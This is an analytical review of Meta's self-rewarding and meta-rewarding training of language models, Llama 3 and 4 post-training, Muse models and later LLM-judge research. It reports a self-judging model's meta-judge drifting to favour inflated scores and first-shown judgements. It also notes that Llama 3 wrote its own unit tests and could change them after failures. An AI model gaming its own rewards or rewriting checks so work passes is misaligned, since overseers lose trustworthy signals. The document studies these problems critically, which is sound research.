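| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Meta-rewarding training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 22.9% to 39.4%. That put the model ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus, although it has only 8 billion parameters. Its answers hardly got longer, so length explains little of the gain. The 22.9% came from the public leaderboard, but the original model scored 24.57% when the researchers ran it themselves, probably because they formatted the prompts differently. By their own measurement, the improvement was about 15 points instead of 16.5.

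Most of this improvement didn't depend on the meta-judge, because self-rewarding with length control reached 35.5% without it. After three rounds the two methods were only 0.58 points apart. Meta-rewarding's lead of almost four points appeared in the fourth round, after the researchers had stopped training the judge. The earlier judge training may have had a delayed effect, but ρ also changed in the fourth round.

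The two models also had different length-control settings. The self-rewarding model is labelled as having length control, but its ρ was 0 for the first three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while the meta-rewarding model's was much higher from the second round on. In the first two rounds, the researchers also took the finished models from different points in training, without explaining how they chose them. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-judge. A test with ρ at 0.3 showed that raising it in the last round alone would not have closed the gap, but nobody reported the effect of raising it in earlier rounds.

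On Arena-Hard the advantage was smaller still. The meta-rewarding model finished at 29.1% (95% confidence interval 26.8% to 31.2%) and the self-rewarding model at 27.3% (25.3% to 29.5%). The intervals overlap, and the self-rewarding model had been slightly ahead after the third round. Of the meta-rewarding model's total gain of 8.5 points, 3.6 came from the human-ranked judging examples, before the model had trained on any of its own output.

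On MT-Bench, which includes a second turn of conversation, the score for the first turn rose from 8.32 to 8.74 out of 10, and the score for the second fell from 7.91 to 7.84. The self-rewarding model lost more on the second turn, finishing at 7.68. Some loss was to be expected because all the training prompts were single questions.

The model improved in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval questions, including science and literature. It improved only slightly in mathematics, as the self-rewarding models had.

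The researchers didn't ask people to rate the answers, so the evidence that the answers improved comes entirely from GPT-4's judgments. They also reported no safety tests. Meta had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for safety, and four rounds of training on a scoring prompt with no safety criterion could have weakened the effects of that training.

### Comparison with outside judges

The researchers also compared their result with *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), or SPPO, which trained the same starting model in repeated rounds but used an outside model to rank the answers. SPPO reached 38.77%, slightly below meta-rewarding's 39.44%. The researchers considered this notable because SPPO used what they called a strong reward model.

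The outside model was PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, according to *S-SPPO* (2026). The model that judged itself is 20 times as large. SPPO also took three rounds instead of four, and its ordinary win rate was slightly higher, at 39.85% against 39.45%. The two methods are best regarded as equal on this benchmark. It's still remarkable that a model could match this result by judging itself, even though the outside judge was small.

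Repeated rounds may not have been necessary either. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports results for ordinary DPO on the same starting model, with an outside model ranking the answers. DPO scored 39.18% on AlpacaEval and 34.1% on Arena-Hard, where it was five points above meta-rewarding. With ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, its AlpacaEval score rose to 47.19%. *SimPO* (2024) also reports a marked improvement from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM.

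These experiments used other prompts, so they can't show exactly how much a better judge helps. But changing the outside judge made an eight-point difference in *AlphaPO*, about twice the largest advantage from the meta-judge. Differences of a few points also call for some caution, because *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports 41.84% for a later run of DPO on the same starting model, almost three points above the figure in *AlphaPO*.

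The meta-rewarding researchers tried an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B. After one round of training with it, the language model scored 24.63%, lower than before. They suspected that Starling gave long answers higher scores. Given the success of PairRM and ArmoRM, the failure probably had more to do with Starling than with outside judges in general.

### Agreement with GPT-4 and with people

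If the diagnosis was right, training the judge should have made it more accurate. The researchers tested this in three ways. All figures are percentages, with ties counted as half.

| Model | GPT-4-chosen pairs | Self-chosen pairs | Human rankings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.95 | 55.80 | 62.81 |
| After the judging examples | 51.48 | 61.66 | 63.20 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 52.67 | 54.89 | 64.14 |
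| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 52.97 | 64.44 | 61.48 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 56.54 | 60.06 | 57.73 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 55.05 | 61.57 | 66.64 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 58.63 | 63.43 | 63.35 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 57.44 | 64.50 | 62.96 |

For the first test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The researchers kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. The starting model agreed with GPT-4 on 55.95% of these pairs, and after four rounds of meta-rewarding it agreed on 57.44%, a difference of two or three pairs. With so few pairs, chance could easily produce a larger change.

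In the second test, which is closer to what happens in training, each model scored seven answers and picked its own best and worst, and GPT-4 then compared those two. The meta-rewarding model improved from 55.80% to 64.50%. It was well ahead of the self-rewarding model after two rounds, but by the fourth round the self-rewarding model had reached 64.44% with no direct training on its judgments.

That result is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis. If a lack of judge training held self-rewarding back, its judging should have stayed behind. The meta-rewarding model's lead on AlpacaEval was smallest after the third round. This weakens the possible defence that a better judge in the middle rounds gave the model better pairs to learn from, because those pairs should have had an effect at that point.

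The third test used 580 Open Assistant answers to 190 prompts, which people had ranked. Agreement with those rankings fell sharply in the first round of meta-rewarding, rose to 66.64% in the second and ended at 62.96%, almost exactly where the starting model had been. The researchers acknowledged that the improvement didn't last. They thought this was probably because the model was training on its own answers, which had become less like answers written by people. They also listed the model's limited improvement in judging other writers' answers as a weakness of the method.

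The 2025 version omits both admissions, although the figures are still in its appendix. It also moves the GPT-4-chosen pairs to the appendix and keeps the more favourable self-chosen pairs in the main text. As a result, the main text alone makes the judge look better than the full results do.

### How the scores became inflated

The meta-judge was meant to pick the more accurate of two judgments, but it increasingly picked the one that gave the higher score. When the scores differed, it did this 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time after one round of training.

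The first figure isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since the higher score may often have been right. The second is a much stronger sign, because the model's scores had varied the most on these answers, and the highest score is very unlikely to have been correct almost every time.

The training procedure could have turned a mild preference for high scores into a strong one. Each judgment was compared with many others, and only those with the highest and lowest Elo ratings became a training pair. A small advantage for high scores in each comparison would therefore become much larger among the chosen judgments. DPO then made judgments that gave high scores more probable, and the same weights served as the meta-judge in the next round. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the sequence of events.

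The second round of judge training used pairs selected by this biased meta-judge. After that round, the judge gave a fixed set of answers an average score above 4.7 out of 5, up from 4.1. The answers hadn't changed, so the increase couldn't have come from better writing.

Higher scores do no harm if every answer's score rises by the same amount, because DPO uses only their order, but the scale stops at 5. As scores approach the maximum, good and very good answers receive nearly the same number, and it becomes harder to find pairs that differ. The judge sometimes gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt called for whole points. The researchers saw some benefit in this, because the fractions helped to separate good answers. The judge's agreement with human rankings was highest after this round, so it could still put answers in order despite the inflated scores.

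Position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one shown first 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second, so by then its choices hardly depended on the judgments' reasoning. The weighting could reduce the influence of these choices, but it couldn't recover a preference that they didn't contain.

The researchers said that this bias hindered further improvement in the third round. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the third and fourth, they trained the meta-rewarding model only on pairs of answers, the same way a self-rewarding model with length control is trained.

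The researchers suggested using a more detailed scoring system or comparing answers directly, either of which might keep scores from bunching near the top. Neither would solve the underlying problem that the meta-judge has the same weights as the judge and is likely to share its mistakes.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes an alternative in which several models assess each judgment and discard the unreliable ones. The method's developers reported precision gains of more than 15% on a benchmark for judges. Silva and colleagues still doubt that adding layers of model judges can achieve much, because different models have similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks consistency rather than truth. The meta-rewarding results support that concern, since even consistency got worse when the order of the judgments changed.

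Other researchers have continued to work on the problem. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from a similar diagnosis, that a model can't learn from a judge that fails to recognize good answers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether judging the judges corrects their biases or compounds them. In Wu's experiment, the biases compounded within two rounds.

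### The claim of no human supervision

The abstract of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls the method unsupervised and presents the results as evidence that models can improve "without human supervision". This is accurate for the four rounds themselves, during which nobody ranked an answer or corrected a judgment.

Meta-rewarding started from a Llama 3 model whose fine-tuning data included more than 10 million human-annotated examples, according to Meta's model card. When it announced the model, Meta (2024) attributed some of the biggest improvements in quality to carefully selecting and repeatedly checking such data. The earlier self-rewarding experiments had started from a pretrained model with no chat training, so in this respect meta-rewarding depended more on human feedback.

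The judging examples were another human contribution, since they were based on human rankings. The researchers mention this exception in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was itself trained with human feedback, wrote the prompts. People also wrote the scoring criteria, raised ρ when answers became too long, and ended the judge training after two rounds.

A more accurate claim would be that a model with extensive human training can improve its answers further without new human labels. This is useful because labels are expensive and many developers can download a finished chat model. But it doesn't show that human feedback is unnecessary. To test that, the researchers would have had to start from a pretrained model and leave out the judging examples, which they didn't do.

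"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" concludes that self-improvement is a promising route to "super alignment", which means keeping control of AI systems whose work people can no longer judge. The experiment had a small model answer ordinary questions and compared its judging with GPT-4's and with human rankings. Its judgments agreed with people's no better at the end than at the start, so the results offer little evidence about judging work beyond human ability.

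## What Meta's released models used, from Llama 3 to 2026

Meta published its main paper on Llama 3 in July 2024, the same month as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, in which the research group had a model judge its own judgments. The team behind Meta's released models was still paying people to compare answers, and described its annotation process as "similar to Llama 2".

### Comparisons and edits by people

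For each prompt, Llama 3's annotators chose the better of two answers from different models and, as in the Llama 2 project, rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. The team had trained the models in different ways, so some were stronger at a particular skill, such as programming.

Meta also added an editing step. Annotators could improve the chosen answer themselves, or tell the model what to fix and have it try again. Some prompts therefore had three answers in a clear order:

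edited > chosen > rejected

This ranking contains three comparisons instead of one. It also brings back some of the human writing that Meta had largely given up during the Llama 2 project, though editing is easier than writing from scratch because the annotator starts with the better of two model answers.

Llama 3's developers trained only on pairs in which one response was rated "significantly better" or "better" than the other. They discarded closer pairs, which had been a growing problem during the Llama 2 project, but do not report how many.

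The reward model used the same ranking loss as Llama 2's, but without the margin for strong preferences. The margin would have made less difference anyway, because filtering left only two of the four ratings. The developers described a single reward model covering different capabilities, where Llama 2 had used two.

The team ran the process in six rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest models each time. It trained the reward model on all the suitable comparisons gathered so far, but for DPO it mainly used the most recent ones, because the answers in them were more like those of the model being trained. This is close to iterative DPO, except that people judged the answers.

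The Llama 3 paper breaks down its comparisons by percentage but doesn't give a total. General English accounted for 82%, programming for 7%, reasoning and tool use for 6%, and other languages for 5%. The average example was 1,042 tokens long, compared with 799 for Llama 2. The model card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists more than 10 million human-annotated examples, but that figure covers fine-tuning data in general, so it isn't directly comparable to Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons.

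### Answers written and graded by models

People still compared answers for Llama 3, but models wrote most of the answers used to fine-tune it. For each prompt from annotation, the latest model usually generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. Meta added synthetic examples for particular skills and only small amounts of human-curated data.

The developers also used models to help choose which examples to keep. The reward model scored each example, and they counted the top quarter as high quality. Separately, they prompted Llama 3 to grade general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following, and tone, and counted only those with full marks as high quality.

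The two graders often disagreed, so the team kept an example if either of them approved it. If Llama gave full marks to 40 out of 100 examples, and 12 of those were also among the reward model's top 25, the team would keep 53. The team chose this rule because it had the best recall on an internal test, meaning that it missed the fewest good examples. However, recall doesn't measure how many bad examples get through, and a rule that requires only one grader's approval will let in more of them.

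Using Llama as a grader resembles the self-rewarding method, but Llama had a smaller role here. Its grades filtered examples for the model to imitate, and the preference pairs still relied on annotators' choices.

Filtering by a model judge could also make the training set worse. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored some programming answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and the developers kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

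The division of work varied by type of data:

| Training data | Who or what wrote the answers | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Meta's latest models, with some human edits | Annotators |
| General fine-tuning answers | Llama 3 | A reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Synthetic programming solutions | Llama 3 | Code-checking programs and tests |
| Explanations and documentation of code | Llama 3 | Llama 3, using the original code as a reference |
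| Mathematics solutions | Llama 3 | Known answers, Llama 3 itself and reward models |
| Use of search engines and other tools | Llama 3 | Annotators, who also edited some messages |
| Answers to factual questions | Llama 3 | Llama 3, using the source text as a reference |

In the last of these, Llama 3 wrote a question about a passage from its pretraining data, answered it several times, and judged the answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, and the team trained it to give that instead. Unlike the self-rewarding models, Llama 3 could look up the correct answer when judging.

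Annotators found very long documents too tedious to read, so Meta relied mostly on synthetic data for those. For tool use, it relied more on people. Meta first trained the model on some synthetic examples, then had annotators compare two of the model's messages at each step and edit one if both had major problems. Rejection sampling had brought no gains on Meta's tool benchmarks.

### Training the 405B model on its own code

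Llama 3's developers also tried training their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on programming data it had generated itself. This didn't help and could even make the model worse, although the 8B and 70B models had improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model.

The team's solution was to run the code. It produced about one million programming dialogues in the following way:

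1. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code.
2. It solved each problem and explained its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, which are programs that detect mistakes in code without running it, checked the solution.
4. The model wrote unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected results, and the team ran them with the solution.
5. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried to correct its work.
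6. The team kept only the dialogues that passed every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. Those corrections depended on the results of running the code, which the model didn't have when it wrote the solutions.

The check was imperfect because the model also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure. A wrong solution can pass a wrong test, and the developers acknowledged that they could not guarantee complete correctness. Even so, running a program is a more reliable check than asking the model to judge its own code.

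This result is consistent with the self-rewarding experiments, whose gains came from DPO rather than from imitating the model's own answers. But the self-rewarding models improved little at mathematics and reasoning, where Llama 3's developers could often check answers against a known solution or by running code.

### What Llama 3 took from research

Llama 3 and the self-rewarding models both used DPO, but this alone doesn't show that the research group influenced the product. DPO came from outside Meta. Llama 3's developers also tried PPO, which Meta had used for Llama 2, but chose DPO because they found that it needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

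One small part of the training has a clearer connection. The developers added a second term to the DPO loss, similar to one that Pang and colleagues had used in 2024:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 × imitation loss on the chosen answer

Richard Yuanzhe Pang led that work and was also the second author of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable.

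The added term addresses a weakness in DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 and lowering the rejected one's by 6 produces the same DPO loss as lowering them by 10 and 20, although in the second case the model has become less likely to write the answer people preferred. The term gives the second case a higher loss. The developers found that it also helped keep the format of the answers stable.

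Llama 3 therefore adopted a technique from the people working on self-rewarding models, but not their central idea of replacing human judges.

### Llama 4

Meta changed the order of training with its next generation, Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models, Scout and Maverick, in April. The reference page *Llama 4* quotes Meta's summary of their post-training, which began with a light round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by online reinforcement learning and then a light round of DPO. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes during training, as Llama 2-Chat did with PPO. Meta had concluded that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO could "over-constrain the model".

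Meta also used Llama models to choose training data. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, it removed the 50% of examples that Llama models judged easiest, and 95% for Behemoth, a much larger model. This task differs from the one in the self-rewarding work, since a model can recognize an easy question without being able to tell which of two good answers is better.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta has disclosed, lists the same three stages. There is little in their names to show where the feedback came from. The preference pairs for DPO could have come from people or models, and the rewards for reinforcement learning could have come from people, models or tests with a known result.

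Meta also used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, in Llama 4's pretraining data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. A model can learn from those conversations what people ask for, but when a person sees only one answer, the conversation doesn't show whether they would have preferred another.

### Muse and rewards for correct answers

In April 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". If two solutions to a mathematics problem are both correct, the one that used less reasoning gets the higher reward.

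On some tests, the penalty changed how the model learned. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with much less reasoning, and then improved further by reasoning for longer again. Meta does not give the penalty's formula or size.

Meta had already used correctness in training Llama 3 on code, where tests selected examples for the model to imitate. Muse Spark's training extended this by making the reward depend directly on whether the answer was right. Meta reported that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose steadily as training continued, whether measured on a single attempt or as at least one success in 16. Accuracy also improved on tasks the model hadn't seen.

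These measurements require a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. For a mathematics problem, that can be as simple as comparing the final number with the known answer. Neither a paid annotator nor a model judge has to choose the better of two attempts, and the length and polish of the explanation don't affect the result.

Many requests to a chat assistant have no correct answer, though, and the announcement doesn't explain how Muse Spark learned to handle those. It mentions neither preference comparisons nor model judges. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's training data or methods. The emphasis on correctness is therefore good evidence that Meta added a new source of reward, but not that it stopped using the old ones.

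Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented a larger Muse model in October, trained on long software projects and other extended tasks. Meta compared the model's performance on the kinds of tasks that post-training had focused on with its performance on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the pattern for the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 would have predicted, which Meta attributed to a stronger pretrained model. On this account, some of the improvement came from pretraining, before any human or model feedback.

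The newest release is Muse Ember, which appeared in November, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Meta designed it for work that AI agents repeat all day, such as using tools, extracting information and completing parts of programming jobs. Programs can check the results of much of this work, so it is well suited to training with rewards for correctness, but this doesn't establish how Meta trained Muse Ember.

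### Muse as a reviewer of its own training

For its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta had a Muse model assess its own training data, which superficially resembles self-rewarding. The company sampled supervised fine-tuning examples and answers from reinforcement learning, with the rewards those answers had received. Muse rated how concerned it was about each example and whether it would endorse being trained on it, and could add free-form comments. Other copies of the model then combined the reviews into one report for Meta's staff.

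Muse endorsed most of the fine-tuning examples. Its criticisms included confident answers with unverifiable details, and reasoning that didn't match the final answer. It was more likely to endorse the reinforcement learning examples only with changes. It questioned what the rewards seemed to favour, citing cases where careful answers had apparently scored lower than more fluent or compliant ones.

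If Muse's account of those cases was right, some of its rewards did not come from a simple test of correctness. A reward model trained on people's choices could favour fluent answers, and so could a language model used as a judge. But the account came from the model under evaluation, and Meta warned that such reports could be incomplete, mistaken or misleading.

Meta treated the reviews as advice that its staff could ignore, whereas the scores in self-rewarding training directly determined what the model learned.

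Meta also had the model review its work after release. Each night, fresh copies of Muse Spark reviewed about a thousand real conversations, and another copy summarized their comments. Meta used copies partly for privacy, because its staff then saw only the summary rather than the conversations. The comments were often about the conflict between giving a short answer and a thorough one. They also included suggested changes to some of the model's guidelines, including the scripts for helping people in distress. Model judges can be useful for this without being better than people, because people weren't going to read those conversations anyway.

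### Scale AI and human data since 2025

While its models were taking on more of this work, Meta invested in Scale AI, a company that sells human labour for AI training. It bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025, according to the blog post *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

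The price is more than a thousand times Lambert's estimate for all the Llama 2 comparisons, but Meta was buying part of a company and also gaining Wang, so the price isn't a labelling budget. The investment is better evidence that Meta still valued the data business than that it planned to buy more comparisons like those it used for Llama 2.

Data production also remained important at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that a unit working alongside Wang's laboratory was building what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The data could come from people, models or both.

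There is more direct evidence of human work in the Muse models themselves. Meta worked with over 1,000 physicians to curate training data for Muse Spark's answers about health. Their role was very different from that of Llama 2's annotators. A model that already writes well can still be wrong about a medicine, and a general annotator might not notice, so Meta apparently needed specialists for this work.

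Meta also continued to use outside vendors to prepare training data. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Distillation normally means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page describes training data "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". That could cover writing, correcting, labelling or choosing between answers, and the card doesn't specify which.

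For safety, Meta fine-tuned Muse Glimmer on selected examples of correct behaviour. It then used reinforcement learning with rewards that penalized violations of its policies and favoured helpful answers to legitimate requests. The aim was much the same as with Llama 2-Chat's two reward models, but the card doesn't explain whether the new rewards came from human comparisons, a model judge or fixed rules. The card recommends Muse Glimmer for judging other models' answers and generating training data.

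Meta still used people to prepare training data, as the physicians and vendors show. It is less clear whether it still pays people to choose between pairs of answers, because neither the Muse Spark announcement nor the Muse Glimmer card mentions such comparisons. Meta has disclosed far less about how it trained these models than it did for Llama 3, so this omission is weak evidence that it stopped collecting them.

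## Meta's later research on model judges, 2024 to 2026

While Meta's product teams moved on to Llama 4 and Muse, the researchers behind the self-rewarding models kept publishing. The weakness of both their self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops was that the model learned from its own judgments of its work, with nothing outside the loop to correct them. In most of the group's later methods, the researchers know which answer is right, or at least probably better, before the model judges the answers.

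### Answers with a known solution

The group first tried this on mathematics, where self-rewarding had brought little improvement. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) kept the repeated rounds of DPO but replaced the model's judgement with an answer key. It appeared in April 2024, three months before the meta-rewarding paper.

The researchers started with Llama 2-Chat 70B and about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the dataset's. The researchers then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem. This gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round, compared with fewer than 11,000 from both rounds of self-rewarding combined.

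The model's accuracy on GSM8K's test problems rose over four rounds from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%. In the self-rewarding experiments, scores on the same test had fallen in both rounds. The gains shrank each round, perhaps because the model kept seeing the same problems. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round, so fresh answers from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

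The answer key wasn't enough by itself. Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%, below the 63.5% from training the model to imitate the dataset's own solutions. Reaching 73.1% required the extra imitation term that Meta later used in Llama 3. Without that term, correct solutions became less probable during training.

Pang and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning still counted as correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, which excludes most of what people ask a chat assistant.

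### Comparisons with a known worse answer

In August 2024, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, described a way to create something like an answer key for ordinary requests. Instead of deciding which of two existing answers was better, they produced one answer that was meant to be worse:

1. They selected 20,582 requests that called for reasoning from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
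2. A model answered each request normally. This became the chosen answer.
3. The model wrote a similar request with a different meaning and answered that one well. This second answer became the rejected answer to the original request.
4. The judge compared the two answers 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time.
5. The researchers discarded every judgement that picked the wrong answer and kept one of the remaining ones at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair.
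6. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgements they had kept, then used the improved judge to repeat steps 4 to 6.

If someone asks for a training plan for a first 10-kilometre run, the altered request might ask for a plan for a first marathon. The marathon plan can be clear, detailed and sensible, but it doesn't answer the original request, so the judge has to read that request to see what is wrong. When the researchers asked a model directly for a bad answer, the resulting judge was less accurate.

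The meta-judge had drifted towards favouring judgements that gave high scores. Giving high scores doesn't help a judge that is trained to choose between two answers. The judge can't rely on the order of the answers either, because the researchers shuffled them and kept equal numbers of verdicts in favour of the first and second positions.

They tested the judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. For comparison, they trained the same model on HelpSteer2, an open dataset with about 10,000 human annotations:

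| Training data | After one round (%) | Best result after repeated rounds (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic pairs | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |

The paper compares 88.3% for synthetic pairs with 85.6% for human labels, but the first figure comes from five rounds of training and the second from one. After one round, the human labels gave the better judge, although there were only about half as many. With repeated training on both datasets, the synthetic pairs came out 1.3 points ahead. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, slightly higher than either judge. Synthetic pairs could therefore replace human labels for this purpose with little or no loss of accuracy, which is a considerable saving, but they were not clearly better.

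The judge also improved less at predicting what people would choose. Its agreement with human ratings on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9% overall, but fell in some rounds. On HelpSteer2's validation set, agreement rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The largest gains on RewardBench were in safety and in a category of deliberately difficult chat questions. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points in reasoning, although all the training requests were about reasoning.

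"Self-taught" also somewhat overstates the method's independence, because Mixtral, a model from another company, wrote both answers in each pair and all the judgements for the first round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a starting model that already fits human preferences reasonably well. Llama-3-70B-Instruct met this requirement because Meta had trained it on human feedback.

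### Judges that reason before deciding

The self-rewarding models had judged every answer with the same five-point prompt. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2025), Saha, Li and colleagues introduced EvalPlanner, a method in which the judge instead works out its own criteria for each request.

The judge first reads only the request and writes a plan for evaluating the answers. If the request is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a paragraph, the plan might be to check that the answer includes both, matches the paragraph, and contains nothing else. The judge then applies the plan to two answers and gives a verdict.

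Saha and colleagues used about 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. Most came from the *Self-Taught Evaluators* method, and the rest were correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For each pair, the model wrote five plans for judging the answers and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. This gave 40 judgements per pair, some right and some wrong. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the reasoning that had led to the right verdict. Wang and colleagues had trained their judge only on correct judgements.

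EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained to imitate correct reasoning scored 86.8%, barely above the 86.2% scored by a judge trained to give verdicts without reasoning. Adding DPO on correct and incorrect reasoning raised the score to 90.5%. Training on the contrast between good and bad reasoning therefore helped more than training the model to write out its reasoning.

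Saha and colleagues tried two starting models, and the results were less consistent outside RewardBench. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the score of the version built on Llama 3.1 rose from 50.3% to 50.9%, while that of the version built on Llama 3.3 rose from 48.6% to 56.6%.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of synthetic pairs but replaced DPO with online reinforcement learning, so the judge learned continually from its latest version's judgements rather than from two large batches of prepared examples, as in EvalPlanner. The judge wrote several judgements of each pair and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then made the judgements that scored above the group's average more probable.

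J1 also addressed position bias, which had helped to end the meta-judge's training. In one version, the judge earned its reward only if it picked the right answer in both orders. A judge that always chooses the first answer is right half the time, so it would normally earn half of the available reward, but under this rule it earns none. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the rule reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on one benchmark.

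Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The other contains real people's votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the 70-billion-parameter judges:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, correct answers | PPE, people's votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
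| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting model | 85.4 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner | 93.8 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1 | 93.3 | 72.9 | 66.3 |

J1's combined PPE score was 69.6%, compared with 67.9% for EvalPlanner, though EvalPlanner remained slightly ahead on RewardBench. Both judges were better than the model they started from at recognizing correct answers, but hardly better at predicting people's votes. This is to be expected, because the worse answer in each of their training pairs either was based on a misreading of the request or got the mathematics wrong. A judge could learn little from such pairs about which of two competent answers a person would prefer.

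Position bias also remained, with about a fifth of the 70B judge's verdicts changing when the answers swapped places. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so order can't affect it, but it sometimes gave both answers the same score. At 70B, this happened in 13.7% of pairs in PPE's correctness test and 16.6% in JudgeBench.

J1's first author worked in GenAI and the others at FAIR, so the two groups were collaborating on model judges by 2025. However, the paper doesn't connect J1 with any released model.

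*Self-Taught Evaluators*, EvalPlanner and J1 measured how well a model judged, but not whether its judgements could train a better chat model. Saha and colleagues left that to future work. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* takes up the question by using a reasoning judge, trained with reinforcement learning, to generate the rewards for post-training. The team presents this as more flexible than a reward model that gives only a number or a checker that needs a known answer.

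### Learning from users' conversations

In September 2025 the group returned to human feedback, this time from users instead of paid annotators. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators judge isolated questions in an artificial setting, while real users have their own goals and often explain what is wrong with an answer.

The researchers had GPT-4o classify the messages people sent to ChatGPT in WildChat. Of these, 26.5% retried an earlier request with some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail, and only 1.25% expressed praise. In a sample of 5,000, about half of users preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a judge that always favoured long answers would suit some users and annoy others.

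Jin and colleagues turned the conversations into preference pairs in two ways. In the first, the model revised its answer using the user's follow-up message. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In the second, which also worked for requests with no follow-up, the model summarized the user's past conversations as a "persona" and generated 64 answers to a request. A reward model used the persona to score the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair.

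In a small blind study, ten people compared the resulting models' answers with those of the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They preferred the new models' answers in 72.6% of comparisons for the first method and 74.0% for the second. Almost any further training might have helped, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from users' feedback. Comparing each method with versions of it that ignored the user is more useful for measuring that. Both figures in the table are win rates judged by a model. The first test simulates the user's own preferences, and the second is length-controlled AlpacaEval.

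| Training | Simulated user (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewritten answers, without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
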